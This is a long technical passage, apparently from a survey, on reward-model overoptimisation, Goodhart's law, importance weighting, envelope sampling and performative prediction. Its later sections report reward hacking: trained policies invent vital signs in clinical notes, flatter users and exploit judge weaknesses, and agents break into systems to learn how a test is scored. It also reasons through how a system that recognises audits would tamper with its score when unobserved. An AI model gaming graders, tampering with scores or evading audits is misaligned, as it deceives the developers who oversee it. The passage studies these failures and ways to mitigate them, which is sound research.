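| DAPA-CKD | 4,041 | 0.747 | 0.876 | 1.25 | 1.46 |
| ALTITUDE | 8,150 | −0.001 | 2.321 | 0.00 | 3.88 |

With ALTITUDE, the largest trial, the robust method discarded the surrogate. The prediction that assumed independence was more than twice the direct estimate, but its standard error was 8.4, so this is weak evidence that the choice was justified. Discarding the surrogate is also a sign of how conservative the criterion can be, since the surrogate is the same measurement taken six months earlier.

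In a comparison of two support assistants, a judge can score both versions' replies to the same ticket, so only Δ_Y is unknown.

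## Optimising where the reward was never checked

Suppose surgeons had operated on every large kidney stone and treated every small one through a puncture. However many patients they had treated, nobody could have learned from their records how well the puncture works on large stones. Statisticians who compare treatments using patient records therefore assume overlap, which means that every kind of patient has some chance of getting either treatment. *A First Course in Causal Inference* writes this as 0 < e(X) < 1, where e(X) is the probability that a patient with characteristics X gets one particular treatment rather than the other.

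Many analyses need e(X) to stay at least a fixed distance from 0 and 1. *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) shows that this is very restrictive when there are many characteristics, because the two groups must then have nearly equal averages on most of them. Long texts raise the same difficulty. If the KL divergence between two policies is only 0.05 nats per token, it adds up to 10 nats over a 200-token reply, and a labelled sample of one policy's replies may contain almost none that resemble the other's.

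### Importance weighting

When there is overlap, a company can use labels on an old policy's outputs to evaluate a new policy. It gives each output y the weight w(y) = π_new(y)/π_old(y). For any quantity f,

E_new[f] = E_old[w f].

In the example with a careful and a reassuring reply, the tilt at β = 2 changes their shares from 90% and 10% to 55% and 45%, so the weights are 0.61 and 4.51. The weighted solve rate is 0.9 × 0.61 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 4.51 × 0.25 = 52%, which is the optimised assistant's true rate. The company can calculate it without sending any customers to the new version.

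Weights can also change which model the company fits. Shimodaira proved in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000) that in large samples the density ratio is the best weight if the model is wrong, and equal weights are best if it is right. Weighting a wrong model by the density ratio moves its estimate to the pseudo-true parameter for the new population. For example, when a straight line is fitted to the curved values of replies of up to 400 words, giving zero weight to replies under 200 words changes its slope from 0 to −2. A correct model has the same parameter in every population, so weighting only adds noise.

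The theorem assumes covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but the outcome for a given input does not. This assumption holds when a policy is being optimised, because the value of a given reply to a given ticket does not depend on which version of the policy wrote it.

A very flexible reward model might be close enough to correct that weights hardly matter. In *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023) prove that the limit of kernel ridge regression, a method that can fit anything from straight lines to very flexible curves, still depends on the weights unless the true function belongs to the model. They also cite a 2019 experiment by Byrd and Lipton, in which weights affected a neural classifier early in training but mattered little once it had separated the classes.

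### The cost of poor overlap

A weighted average can have the right expectation and still be useless. According to Sanz-Alonso and Wang (2020), in *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling*, N weighted observations are worth about N/(1 + χ²) ordinary ones, where

χ² = E_old[w²] − 1,

which is twice the chi-squared divergence as Duchi and Namkoong define it. In the two-reply example, 1 + χ² is 2.4, so 1,000 labels are worth about 420. The loss is small because no weight can exceed 10.

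It is much larger when rewards vary continuously. If the judge's scores are standard normal under the base policy, a tilt at pressure β raises their mean to β and leaves their spread unchanged. The KL divergence is then β²/2, and 1 + χ² is exp(β²).

| Pressure β | KL | exp(KL) | 1 + χ² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 2 | 7.4 | 55 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 90 | 8,100 |
| 4 | 8 | 2,980 | 8.9 million |

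The last two columns differ greatly in how many labels the company would need. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that the number needed is about exp(KL) in a fairly general setting. The variance formula gives a larger number because a few enormous weights dominate it, and *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) notes that the gap between the two numbers can be arbitrarily large. The smaller number is only a rough guide, since at β = 4 the theorem allows an error of a factor of about 50 in either direction. For the 200-token replies, the smaller number is exp(10), or about 22,000 labels.

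One remedy is to flatten the weights by raising them to a power λ between 0 and 1, which *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) also credits to Shimodaira. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (Zhang, Xie and Zhang, 2026) fits models with several values of λ and averages them. Under an exponential tilt, w^λ is proportional to exp(λβr), so flattening fits the model to the policy that a lower pressure, λβ, would produce. The estimates are steadier, but they describe a less optimised assistant than the one the company plans to use.

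### The coverage bound

When developers can choose which outputs to label, they can improve the overlap. Dandapanthula and colleagues study a procedure in which developers first draw outputs from a query distribution ρ and have experts label them. The developers then use the labels to correct the judge's score j into a new reward r, and optimise the base policy π₀ against r.

Let h be the true reward. The regret of the final policy is its shortfall from the best possible value of the KL-penalised objective, with h as the reward. Dandapanthula and colleagues prove that

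regret ≤ (β/2) × C × Var_ρ(h − r).

The variance measures the corrected judge's remaining error on outputs from ρ. It excludes any constant error, since adding the same number to every score leaves the tilt unchanged. The coverage factor C is the largest ratio of an output's probability after optimisation to its probability under ρ, taken over the tilts for r, for h and for every reward on the straight line between them. If any of these tilted policies can produce an output that ρ never produces, C is infinite.

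The proof starts from the fact that the regret equals KL(π_r‖π_h)/β, where π_r and π_h are the tilts for r and h. Let r_t = (1 − t)r + th and let π_t be its tilt. Differentiating the logarithm of the normalising constant twice along this path gives

KL(π_r‖π_h) = β² ∫ (1 − t) Var_{π_t}(h − r) dt,

with t running from 0 to 1. Each variance is at most C × Var_ρ(h − r), because moving from ρ to π_t multiplies no output's weight by more than C. The integral of 1 − t is ½, which gives the bound.

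If the company in the two-reply example samples from the base policy at β = 2 but does not correct the judge, the error variance is 0.20 and C is 4.5. The bound on regret is then 0.91, and the actual regret is 0.40.

A judge can be very accurate on the outputs it was tested on and still lead to large regret. Suppose good replies are worth 0, bad ones are worth −1, and the base policy writes a bad one 0.1% of the time. The judge scores good replies correctly but gives bad ones +1. Its mean squared error on the base policy's replies is 0.004, and a test on 500 of them would have a 61% chance of finding no errors. At β = 10, 96% of the optimised policy's replies are bad and the regret is 1.6. The coverage factor is about 960. The bound is loose, at 19, but it correctly links the damage to replies that are rare in the test data.

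A similar problem arises when developers take a reward learned alongside one policy and use it to train another from scratch. The new policy may try behaviour that the first one never showed to the people giving feedback. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, by McKinney, Duan and colleagues, studies failures that occur in this setting.

### Envelope sampling

Nobody can compute C in advance, because it depends on the unknown h. Envelope sampling instead keeps C low for every reward in a set of plausible rewards.

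The set contains every reward j + u whose correction u has a range of at most S and a standard deviation of at most M under π_j, the policy optimised against the current judge. For each output x, the method finds the highest probability that x could have after optimisation against any reward in the set. These maxima form the envelope, and dividing them by their sum Z gives the query distribution ρ*.

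No other distribution has a lower worst-case coverage factor than ρ*. For any ρ, that factor is the largest value of envelope(x)/ρ(x), which is at least the ratio's average under ρ. That average is Z. For ρ*, the ratio is Z everywhere, so its largest value is also Z.

The envelope has a simple formula. If π_j gives x the probability s, then

envelope(x) = s / [s + (1 − s) exp(−βσ)], with σ = min{M/√(s(1 − s)), S}.

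The reward that makes x most probable raises x by σ and leaves every other reply unchanged. In the two-reply example at β = 2, M = 0.75 and S = 1.5 are just large enough for the set to include the true solve rates. The envelope values are then 0.96 for the careful reply and 0.94 for the reassuring one, so each gets about half of the labels. The worst-case coverage factor is 1.9, compared with 9.4 for labels drawn from the base policy.

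To sample from ρ*, developers draw an output from π_j and keep it with probability exp(−βS) × envelope(x)/s. This keeps a larger share of the outputs that are rare under π_j. In the example, they would keep about one draw in ten. When βS is large, the method can become infeasible, and some of the simulated problems would have needed up to 10⁴⁵ draws per accepted sample. In such cases, developers can instead train a model to produce the envelope directly by adding a bonus for rare outputs to the judge's score. This worked in small simulations, but nobody has yet demonstrated it at scale for language models.

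Better coverage helps only if the labels then correct the judge. In the two-reply example, the uncorrected judge's error variance rises from 0.20 under the base policy to 0.56 under the envelope, because more of the sample consists of replies it gets wrong. The bound would therefore be slightly worse than before, at 1.07.

A theorem on a simplified problem shows how many labels the method can save. There is one good output and K bad ones, which the judge overrates and which share a probability of ε under the base policy. Each label corrects the score of one output. Let δ be the acceptable chance of failure. If optimisation is strong enough, 2(K + 1) ln(K/δ) labels from the envelope are enough to correct every bad output. With base-policy labels, many errors remain for any number up to

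(K/2ε) ln[K / (8 ln(1/δ))].

For K = 100, ε = 1% and δ = 5%, about 1,540 envelope labels are enough. With 7,100 labels from the base policy, there is a 95% probability that at least a dozen bad outputs would remain uncorrected. The same would be true with 71 labels from any query distribution, so the envelope is optimal only up to a constant factor.

A real prompt has far more than one good output. In simulations with four bad outputs, the envelope removed over 90% of the regret within 16 labels when there was one good output, but needed 64 labels when there were 13 good outputs. The envelope cannot distinguish harmless rare outputs from harmful ones until someone labels them. A language model can write a very large number of rare but harmless outputs, so the method is practical only if a label on one output also corrects the judge's scores for similar outputs.

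### Eight labelled notes and 256 labelled answers

The first experiment relied on that kind of generalisation. A small language model wrote clinical notes from consultation transcripts, and a judge scored them for completeness. The judge rewarded documented vital signs even if the model had made them up. In one consultation, the doctor said only that the vital signs looked normal. The note listed six invented values, including a blood pressure of 120/80, and the judge gave it full marks.

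GPT-5.6 Terra, a language model, rated eight notes in place of physicians. Another model used those ratings to rewrite the judge's rubric, and the researchers then trained the note-writer against the revised judge. They repeated this with three random seeds. The table gives results after 128 updates.

| | Before training | Labels from base policy | Labels from envelope |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
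| Notes with three or more invented vital signs | 1.6% | 19.8% | 1.0% |
| Quality according to the reference model | 0.651 | 0.563 | 0.658 |
| Completeness according to the original judge | 0.830 | 0.875 | 0.852 |

The sizes of these effects are uncertain because there were only three seeds. The 95% interval for the 19.8% figure runs from 4.7% to 42.2%, though the interval for the difference between the two methods excludes zero. Both methods had a rate of 0.5% after 32 updates, so a run that short would not have shown the problem. The count of invented numbers is probably more trustworthy than the quality ratings, because anyone can check a number against the transcript.

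The rubrics based on ordinary notes did penalise invented vital signs, but only by capping or reducing the score. Those based on envelope notes gave notes with invented vital signs the lowest score for that section. The difference in results may therefore depend on how severe the problem looked in the eight examples, as well as on whether it appeared.

The second experiment used the trivia questions on which a judge rewarded agreement with the user. The error rate was 3.1% before optimisation. After optimisation with 256 labels, it was 33.5% when the labelled answers were drawn from the base policy and 2.1% when they were drawn from the envelope. Labelling all 116 possible answers took about 450 draws from the envelope and more than 14,000 from the base policy. The tilt and the corrections were exact, so only the choice of answers to label can explain the difference. But mistakes are far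 easier to cover when each question has two possible answers than in open-ended text.

Most of the benefit in these experiments came from looking at what the judge-optimised model writes, and only part from the envelope itself. Labelling ordinary samples from π_j, without the envelope, reduced the error on the trivia questions to 4.8%. After 64 updates, 1 of 192 clinical notes had three or more invented vital signs, compared with 4 for the envelope and 29 for the base policy. The two better methods had selected 17 of the same 24 notes for labelling. Labelling ordinary samples takes fewer resources than using the envelope, and is close to the existing practice of collecting new feedback after each round of training.

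The envelope's extra weighting matters more if the judge overrates several rare outputs by different amounts, because π_j then concentrates on the most overrated one. In a simulation with four such outputs, labelling 64 outputs from π_j left regret above 3.4, while labelling 64 from the envelope reduced it below 0.2. The weighting also helps if the judge underrates good outputs, since π_j rarely produces those.

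The guarantee requires the true reward and the corrected judge to lie within the chosen distance of the original judge. Dandapanthula and colleagues acknowledge that developers typically can't verify this, and suggest setting M to the typical gap between h and j on outputs from π_j. But measuring that gap also takes labels. If M or S is too small, the true reward may favour outputs that the envelope hardly covers.

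### Correlated proxies and the chi-squared penalty

Developers can also leave the judge as it is and limit how far the policy moves from the outputs on which the judge is known to work. Laidlaw and colleagues, who consider the unhackable proxies of Skalse and colleagues too rare to be useful, derive a penalty for this purpose from a positive correlation r between the proxy and the true reward under the base policy. For any policy, if we measure both gains over the base policy in standard deviations under that policy,

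true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)],

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence of the new policy from the base.

The bound follows from standardising both rewards and writing the proxy as r × true reward + √(1 − r²) × e, where e has mean 0 and variance 1 under the base policy and is uncorrelated with the true reward. As with the worst case in a chi-squared ball, changing the policy can raise the average of e by at most √χ². The rest of the proxy's gain must come from an increase in the true reward. With r = 0.9, a χ² of 1 and a proxy gain of 0.8 standard deviations, the true reward must rise by at least 0.40 standard deviations.

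This suggests maximising the proxy minus λ√χ², where λ is √(1 − r²) times the proxy's standard deviation. If the bound is positive for the resulting policy, the true reward has improved. Laidlaw and colleagues say that their theorem does not guarantee that a policy with a positive bound exists. For a support assistant, for example, the judge's score may correlate with the solve rate mainly because easy tickets get high scores, and the assistant can't choose its tickets. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, applied within each ticket, the bound can be positive only if more than 1 − r² of the score's variance comes from differences between replies to the same ticket. For r = 0.5, that means more than three-quarters of the variance.

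A chi-squared penalty penalises making rare outputs more likely much more heavily than a KL penalty does. Raising a one-in-a-million reply to 1% of the output adds only 0.08 nats of KL divergence, but its χ² is 100. Kwa and colleagues built policies that get huge scores with almost no KL divergence, and a chi-squared penalty therefore penalises these policies heavily. With a power-law error of k = 3, their √χ² grows like the error threshold t, while the gain in score grows only like √t.

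The penalty also applies to occupancy measures, which record how often a policy takes each action in each situation. KL penalties usually compare action probabilities one situation at a time, and small differences can add up over many steps. In a simulated diabetes task, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step had nearly the same action probabilities as the base policy, but the patient's glucose ended up far outside the healthy range. For single chatbot replies, the two comparisons are equivalent.

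Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in five environments. The table gives the median true reward over five seeds, with each penalty at the strength that worked best. The chi-squared penalty applies to occupancy measures.

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared penalty | Trained on true reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.4 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
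| Pandemic | −12.3 | −29.6 | −12.2 | −11.2 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |
| Tomato-watering robot | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The glucose result supports using occupancy measures, since the penalty on actions gave no improvement in that task. The evidence for chi-squared over KL is weaker. The chatbot scores differ by less than the KL runs' standard deviation of 0.27, and the best result in the pandemic task, −10.2, came from a KL penalty on how often the policy reached each situation. Choosing the best penalty strength also required the true reward, which developers don't have, although the chi-squared penalty worked over a wider range of strengths.

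*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) goes further and trains the policy against the worst reward that has correlation r with the proxy. Its policies had a higher worst-case reward than those trained with Laidlaw and colleagues' method, though this is partly expected because only the new method was trained for that criterion.

### Penalty or labels

The penalty and envelope sampling both control the ratio between an output's probability after optimisation and its probability in the checked data. The average of this ratio under the new policy is 1 + χ², so its maximum is at least that large. The penalty keeps the ratio low by restricting the policy, while envelope sampling does so by changing which outputs are labelled.

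A penalty needs no new labels once r is known, but it can't correct the judge. On the trivia questions, the judge preferred the wrong answer, so a penalty could at best keep the model at its original error rate of 3.1%. Envelope labels reduced the rate to 2.1%, and labels on every answer to 0.06%.

Estimating r also requires labelled replies from the base policy, and a sample of these can miss rare mistakes by the judge. Suppose the true value has a standard deviation of 1 and the judge's score equals it, except on a random 0.1% of replies, which the judge overrates by 10. The correlation is 0.95 and λ should be about 0.3. But a sample of 500 replies has a 61% chance of containing no overrated ones, and the estimated correlation would then be 1 and the penalty zero. Under an exponential tilt at β = 1, 96% of the optimised policy's replies would be overrated, so labelling five of them would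 almost certainly reveal the mistake.

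## Measures that change once they are used for control

In the 1970s, central banks tried to control inflation by setting targets for the growth of the money supply. They relied on measures of money that had tracked the rest of the economy, but those relationships then broke down. In an account reposted in *goodharts law* (2018), the economist Charles Goodhart grants that the oil shock and rising inflation would have weakened them anyway. But the breakdowns seemed worst for the measures that central banks had chosen as targets. In 1975 he summed this up in what he called a throwaway line, that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once people try to use it for control.

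*On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics* (1986), a paper from the Reserve Bank of Australia, cites better evidence. In 1985, Andersen compared several measures of money across developed economies. In each country, the targeted measure had a different relationship to the economy than the untargeted ones did. An oil shock would affect all of a country's measures, so the difference suggests that people responded to the targeting itself. However, central banks had not chosen their targets at random.

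### Campbell and Lucas

Campbell (1976) argued in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* that the more people use a social statistic to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it was meant to monitor. For example, some US police departments were judged by the share of crimes they solved. Officers could raise that share by not recording complaints until they had solved them, which corrupted the statistic. They could also offer a burglar a lighter sentence for confessing to other unsolved burglaries, including some the burglar had probably not committed, which corrupted the justice system as well.

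In another of Campbell's examples, a school program in Texarkana paid contractors according to their pupils' gains in test scores, and the contractors taught the answers to questions on the final test. Campbell admitted that the evidence was mostly anecdotal.

Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, showed that a relationship can fail even if nobody cheats. In one of his examples, consumers spend a share k of their permanent income, an average of expected present and future income in which income i years ahead has weight (1 − d)dⁱ. When income rises unexpectedly by €1, they don't know whether the rise will last, so they raise their forecast for every later year by only 1 − λ, where λ depends on how long past changes lasted. Spending therefore rises at once by

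k[(1 − d) + d(1 − λ)].

With k = 0.9, d = 0.95 and λ = 0.7, this is €0.30. If the government announces a single payment of €1, consumers know it will not recur, so they spend less than €0.05 of it in the first year. If the government instead promises €1 every year, they spend €0.90. An economist who used the €0.30 to predict the effect of either policy would be badly wrong, even if the estimate had no error.

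Lucas stressed that his criticism concerned the difference between the true structure of the economy before a policy change and its true structure afterwards, not errors in estimating that structure. A model's success at short-term forecasting is therefore no evidence that it can predict the effects of a new policy. Taylor (2013), in *The Lucas Critique and Monetary Policy*, notes that the critique gave some economists the impression that their task was impossible, but considers it constructive. Economists can model how people make plans, using quantities such as k and d that may stay the same when policy changes, and then work out how people would respond to each policy.

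Measurement error is an easier problem. Random errors in a judge's score produce the optimizer's curse, but choosing a reply does not change the judge's error on any reply, so shrinkage can correct the forecast. Shrinkage would not have helped Lucas's economist, whose old data contained no error.

### Four ways for a measure to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four mechanisms. The wind farm in the table is their example.

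| Type | What breaks the link between measure and goal | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Regressional | Selecting high scores also selects lucky errors | The highest-scoring of 1,000 replies |
| Extremal | Selection reaches cases where the old relationship does not hold | The line fitted to short replies, used to choose long ones |
| Causal | The regulator's own action changes the relationship | A wind farm that slows the wind its planners had measured |
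| Adversarial | Someone with different goals acts on the measure | Contractors who teach the test answers |

The first two can arise just from selecting among a fixed set of possibilities, whereas the last two require someone to change how the measure or the goal is produced. Manheim and Garrabrant place Campbell's law closest to the adversarial type, but warn that none of their categories exactly matches the original statements. Lucas's consumers fit the causal type best, because they pursue their own interests without trying to move any statistic. Goodhart's remark covers both the causal and adversarial types, since a targeted relationship can fail whether or not anyone means to defeat the target.

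The same act can be causal or adversarial. When a teacher changes grades, the grades stop measuring learning. This is causal if the teacher only runs the course, but adversarial if a school also judges the teacher by those grades.

### Performative prediction

A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave such feedback a general mathematical form. Let θ be a model's parameters, ℓ(Z; θ) its loss on an observation Z, and D(θ) the distribution of the data that arise when people act on the model's predictions. A model is performatively optimal if it minimises

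E[ℓ(Z; θ)] with Z drawn from D(θ),

so that changing θ changes both the predictions and the data. A model θ_S is performatively stable if it minimises the loss on the data that it produces itself, with D(θ_S) held fixed. Retraining a stable model on those data returns the same model.

Stable and optimal predictions can differ. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin whose bias depends on the prediction. If a prediction of p makes the true probability 0.6 + 0.2p, the stable prediction is 75%, because the event then happens 75% of the time. The optimal prediction under squared error is 83%, although the event then happens only 77% of the time. Its expected error is slightly smaller, 0.183 against 0.188, because the higher prediction makes the event more likely and therefore less uncertain. If the event is a loan default, the model with the smaller error also causes more defaults.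 Stability and optimality both concern accuracy, so a stable model can still have harmful effects.

Repeated retraining does not always reach a stable point. Suppose a company predicts a single number θ, and its use of the prediction makes the average outcome 1 + 0.5θ. Retraining under squared error sets the next θ to the last average outcome. Predictions that start at 0 settle at 2, where θ = 1 + 0.5θ. If the average outcome is instead 1 + 1.2θ, predictions that start at 0 grow without limit. There is still a stable point at −5, but retraining moves any other starting prediction further from it.

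| Average outcome | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 5 | Round 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 + 0.5θ | 1 | 1.50 | 1.75 | 1.94 | 2.00 |
| 1 + 1.2θ | 1 | 2.20 | 3.64 | 7.44 | 25.96 |
| 1 − 1.2θ | 1 | −0.20 | 1.24 | 1.59 | −2.36 |
| 1 − 1.2θ, data from all rounds | 1 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The third row resembles gaming. Let θ be the weight that a score gives to some feature, such as the number of citations in an answer. As θ rises, people add more of the feature without the quality that used to come with it, so it becomes a weaker sign of quality. Retraining on only the latest data overcorrects by more each time. Pooling the data from all rounds damps the swings, and θ settles near 0.45.

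The general condition for convergence involves three numbers. The loss must curve upwards in θ at a rate of at least γ, its gradient must change at a rate of at most L as θ or the data change, and moving θ by one unit must move the data by at most ε in Wasserstein distance. Two models that are a distance Δ apart then produce data at most εΔ apart. This changes the gradient by at most LεΔ, so the retrained models are at most LεΔ/γ apart. Retraining converges to a unique stable point if

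ε < γ/L.

For squared error γ = L, so the condition is ε < 1, which holds in the first row of the table and fails in the second and third. Perdomo and colleagues prove that dropping any one of the assumptions can prevent convergence. In a simulation with real credit data, applicants could change features such as their number of open credit lines. Retraining converged when such changes were hard to make and oscillated when they were easy.

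A neural network's loss does not curve upwards everywhere in its weights, so the theorem does not apply to it directly. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) lets the data depend on the network's predictions rather than directly on its weights. Many settings of the weights can produce the same predictions. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023), a survey of later work, describes an extension to generative models that train on their own output. Retraining converges if that output makes up a small enough share of the training data.

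### Berk–Nash equilibrium

Esponda and Pouzo defined Berk–Nash equilibrium in 2016 for agents who choose actions using a wrong model and learn from the results. In equilibrium, the agent's action is optimal given its beliefs, and those beliefs put probability only on the parameter values that bring the model closest, in KL divergence, to the distribution of data that the action produces. The agent therefore believes in the pseudo-true parameter for a distribution that depends on its own behaviour.

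In the earlier example, a reply of x hundred words has value 4x − x². Suppose the company believes the value is ax − x²/2, with a unknown. It sends replies of length x, observes their average value, and concludes that a = 4 − x/2. According to its model, the best length is a. It therefore settles where x = 4 − x/2, at about 267 words, although the best length is 200. Its replies are then worth 3.56 instead of 4.

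More data of the same kind would not reveal the mistake, because the model predicts a value of exactly 3.56 at that length. The company could find the mistake by varying the length slightly, because shorter replies would do better than the model predicts. Refitting can also fail to reach an equilibrium. If the company instead assumes the formula ax − x²/4, which has a quarter of the true curvature, the equilibrium is at 320 words, but each round of refitting multiplies the distance from it by 1.5.

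### Repeated rounds of preference training

Developers often collect new comparisons of an optimised policy's outputs, retrain the reward model on them, and optimise again. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy. A 7-billion-parameter model stood in for the human raters and supplied the true score. Most reward models had only 70 million parameters.

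After one round, the true score fell below zero once the policy was about 200 nats from the base policy. Fourth-round policies that restarted from the base kept a positive score even at such distances. The gap between the reward model's score and the true score also narrowed from round to round. But the gains flattened after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained under every design the researchers tried.

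Training the reward model on data from all rounds worked better than using only the latest round. The damping in the last row of the table could explain this, but pooling also gives the reward model more data. When Wolf and colleagues mixed the rounds while keeping the dataset the same size, the mixture did only slightly better than the latest data, so most of the benefit probably came from having more comparisons.

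Restarting each round from the base policy was the most robust choice. When the researchers continued from the previous policy, the policy could not recover from early overoptimisation, and its average true score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Performative prediction suggests one reason. Restarting satisfies the theory's assumption that the policy's outputs depend only on the current reward model. Continuing from the previous policy makes them depend on every earlier reward model too, so the same reward model can produce different data at different times.

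The simulated rater was consistent and could not be fooled in new ways. Real raters may share errors, and retraining on their choices would preserve those errors.

### Gaming in rubric-based training

For tasks without a checkable answer, developers now often reward a model according to a rubric, a list of criteria that a second language model, the judge, marks as met or not met. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted known weaknesses in the judge's scoring to study how the model being trained finds them. They added 0.5 to the judge's score whenever a reply had a particular feature, such as certain words, a fixed format, a blessing or self-praise. They tested four features on two datasets, one for instruction following and one for health questions.

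In six of the eight runs, the total reward kept rising while the score excluding the bonus stalled or fell. On the health benchmark, the policy scored 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without a bonus, but 36.1 after training with a bonus for self-praise.

On the instruction-following tasks, the policy began gaming the favoured words at step 116, the format at step 301 and self-praise at step 478. The researchers had measured each feature's link with success during the first 60 steps by dividing the odds of finding the feature in a successful reply by the odds of finding it in a failed one. These ratios were 1.09, 0.86 and 0.53, respectively. The order was the same on the health questions, where the policy again exploited the feature with the highest ratio first. Training for success also makes a feature linked with success more common, which may be why the policy finds the bonus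 earlier. With only six runs, the pattern is tentative, but it suggests that a positive correlation with the goal can speed up gaming.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used ordinary rubrics with nothing planted in them. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions with either a weak or a strong judge, and checked the results with three stronger reference models. At each checkpoint, they took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and measured the share that all three reference models rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not rise.

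A stronger judge did not solve the problem, because the rubrics were incomplete. In the medical run with the strong judge, the reference models preferred the trained policy on 86% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78% without it. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded replies for containing something, and only 9% for being correct or leaving something out. Mahmoud and colleagues note that the link between this weighting and the changes in quality is correlational, and they trained each configuration only once.

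Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved in 2020 that if features compete for limited resources and the proxy omits some of them, maximising the proxy pushes every omitted feature to its lowest possible value. Neth objects in *Against Proxy Optimization* that the true value need not fall. In one of his examples, the true value is x + y, the proxy counts only x, neither feature can be negative, and the resource limit is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. Maximising the proxy leads to x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0, so the true value is about 4.25. That is a loss when starting from x = y = 3, where the value is 6, but a small gain when starting from x = y = 2, where it is 4. A model that already writes concise and accurate answers therefore has more to lose from a rubric that does not measure concision or accuracy.

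Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't require a second judge. They had the policy write replies with the rubric in view, then measured how much less probable those replies became when they removed the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to follow the rubric without seeing it. Within each run, the shrinking of the gap correlated with the reference models' score at 0.91 or higher, and the gap was smallest within 100 training steps of that score's peak. The training judge's score kept rising almost to the end, even in runs where the policy had stopped improving.

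Other researchers change the rubric. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tests a method that leaves out a random subset of criteria at every step, and measures gaming by the gap between the training judge's scores and those of a stronger judge from another model family. If all criteria have equal weight and the subsets have a fixed size, the average reward over subsets equals the reward on the full rubric. Dropping criteria may make particular weaknesses harder to exploit, but it can't penalise a fault that no criterion mentions. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs the rubric before training, which could add the missing criteria if a person or model identifies them.

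### Systems that model or alter their grader

The policies in these experiments changed only their replies. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents in a cybersecurity test had broken into another company's systems, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored. An agent with such access might also change its own score, which researchers call wireheading.

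People do similar things. The police officers who left complaints unrecorded altered the records by which others judged them, and the Texarkana contractors had studied the test. Statistical theory allows for strategic behaviour. Perdomo and colleagues include the case in which each applicant changes their features to maximise the benefit minus the cost of the change. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) points out that their general results assume a smooth response rather than modelling what the applicants want. The results also assume that the response is fixed, meaning that using the same model at two different times produces the same data.

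A system that gets better at modelling its grader breaks this premise. Suppose it maximises its average score, which is 0.7 for honest work, 1 for undetected tampering with the score, and −2 for tampering that an audit catches. If developers audit tasks at random at rate p, tampering averages 1 − 3p, so it scores higher than honest work only if p is below 10%. An audit rate of 15% deters it. Now suppose the system learns to recognise half of the audited tasks and does those honestly. Audits cover only about 8% of the remaining tasks, so the system now does better by tampering on those, even though the developers have not changed their audits.

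Some would reply that this is a matter of degree, since people also learn to recognise audits. Strictly speaking, the reply is correct. Each level of skill has its own response function, and a larger model that includes skill has a fixed response function again. Lucas's critique led economists to enlarge their models in the same way. The reply is also consistent with what Mahmoud and colleagues observed. The kinds of judging error that their policies exploited barely changed during training or between judges. The policies mostly found more of the same errors, as one would expect if they were optimising against a fixed judge.

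But the convergence theorem requires limited sensitivity as well as a fixed response function. In the audit example, the system switches from never tampering to tampering whenever it can as the audit rate falls below 10%, so no finite ε limits its sensitivity. Perdomo and colleagues give an example with a similar jump, in which the outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least ½ and 1 otherwise. There is no stable point in their example, and retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever. Developers would also have to know how skilled the next system will be, which data from less skilled systems may not show. The same problem arises with people, but new AI systems can gain skills much faster than a police department or a group of contractors.

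*Surrogate Metric Evaluation is a Causal Inference Problem*, the abstract of a 2026 talk at the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that analysts should study feedback instead of correlation. Its example is the Watt governor, which adjusts a steam engine's steam supply to match demand. Optimising a proxy similarly relies on feedback to make improvements in the proxy match improvements in the goal, and stops being useful when they no longer match.

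For the exponential tilt, correlation and matching are closely connected, because the average true value rises with pressure as long as its covariance with the reward is positive under the current policy. In the earlier example with a straight-line reward for reply length, that covariance reaches zero at a pressure of 0.5, where the true value peaks. Developers can therefore use the correlation to tell when to stop, if they measure it again on each new policy's outputs.

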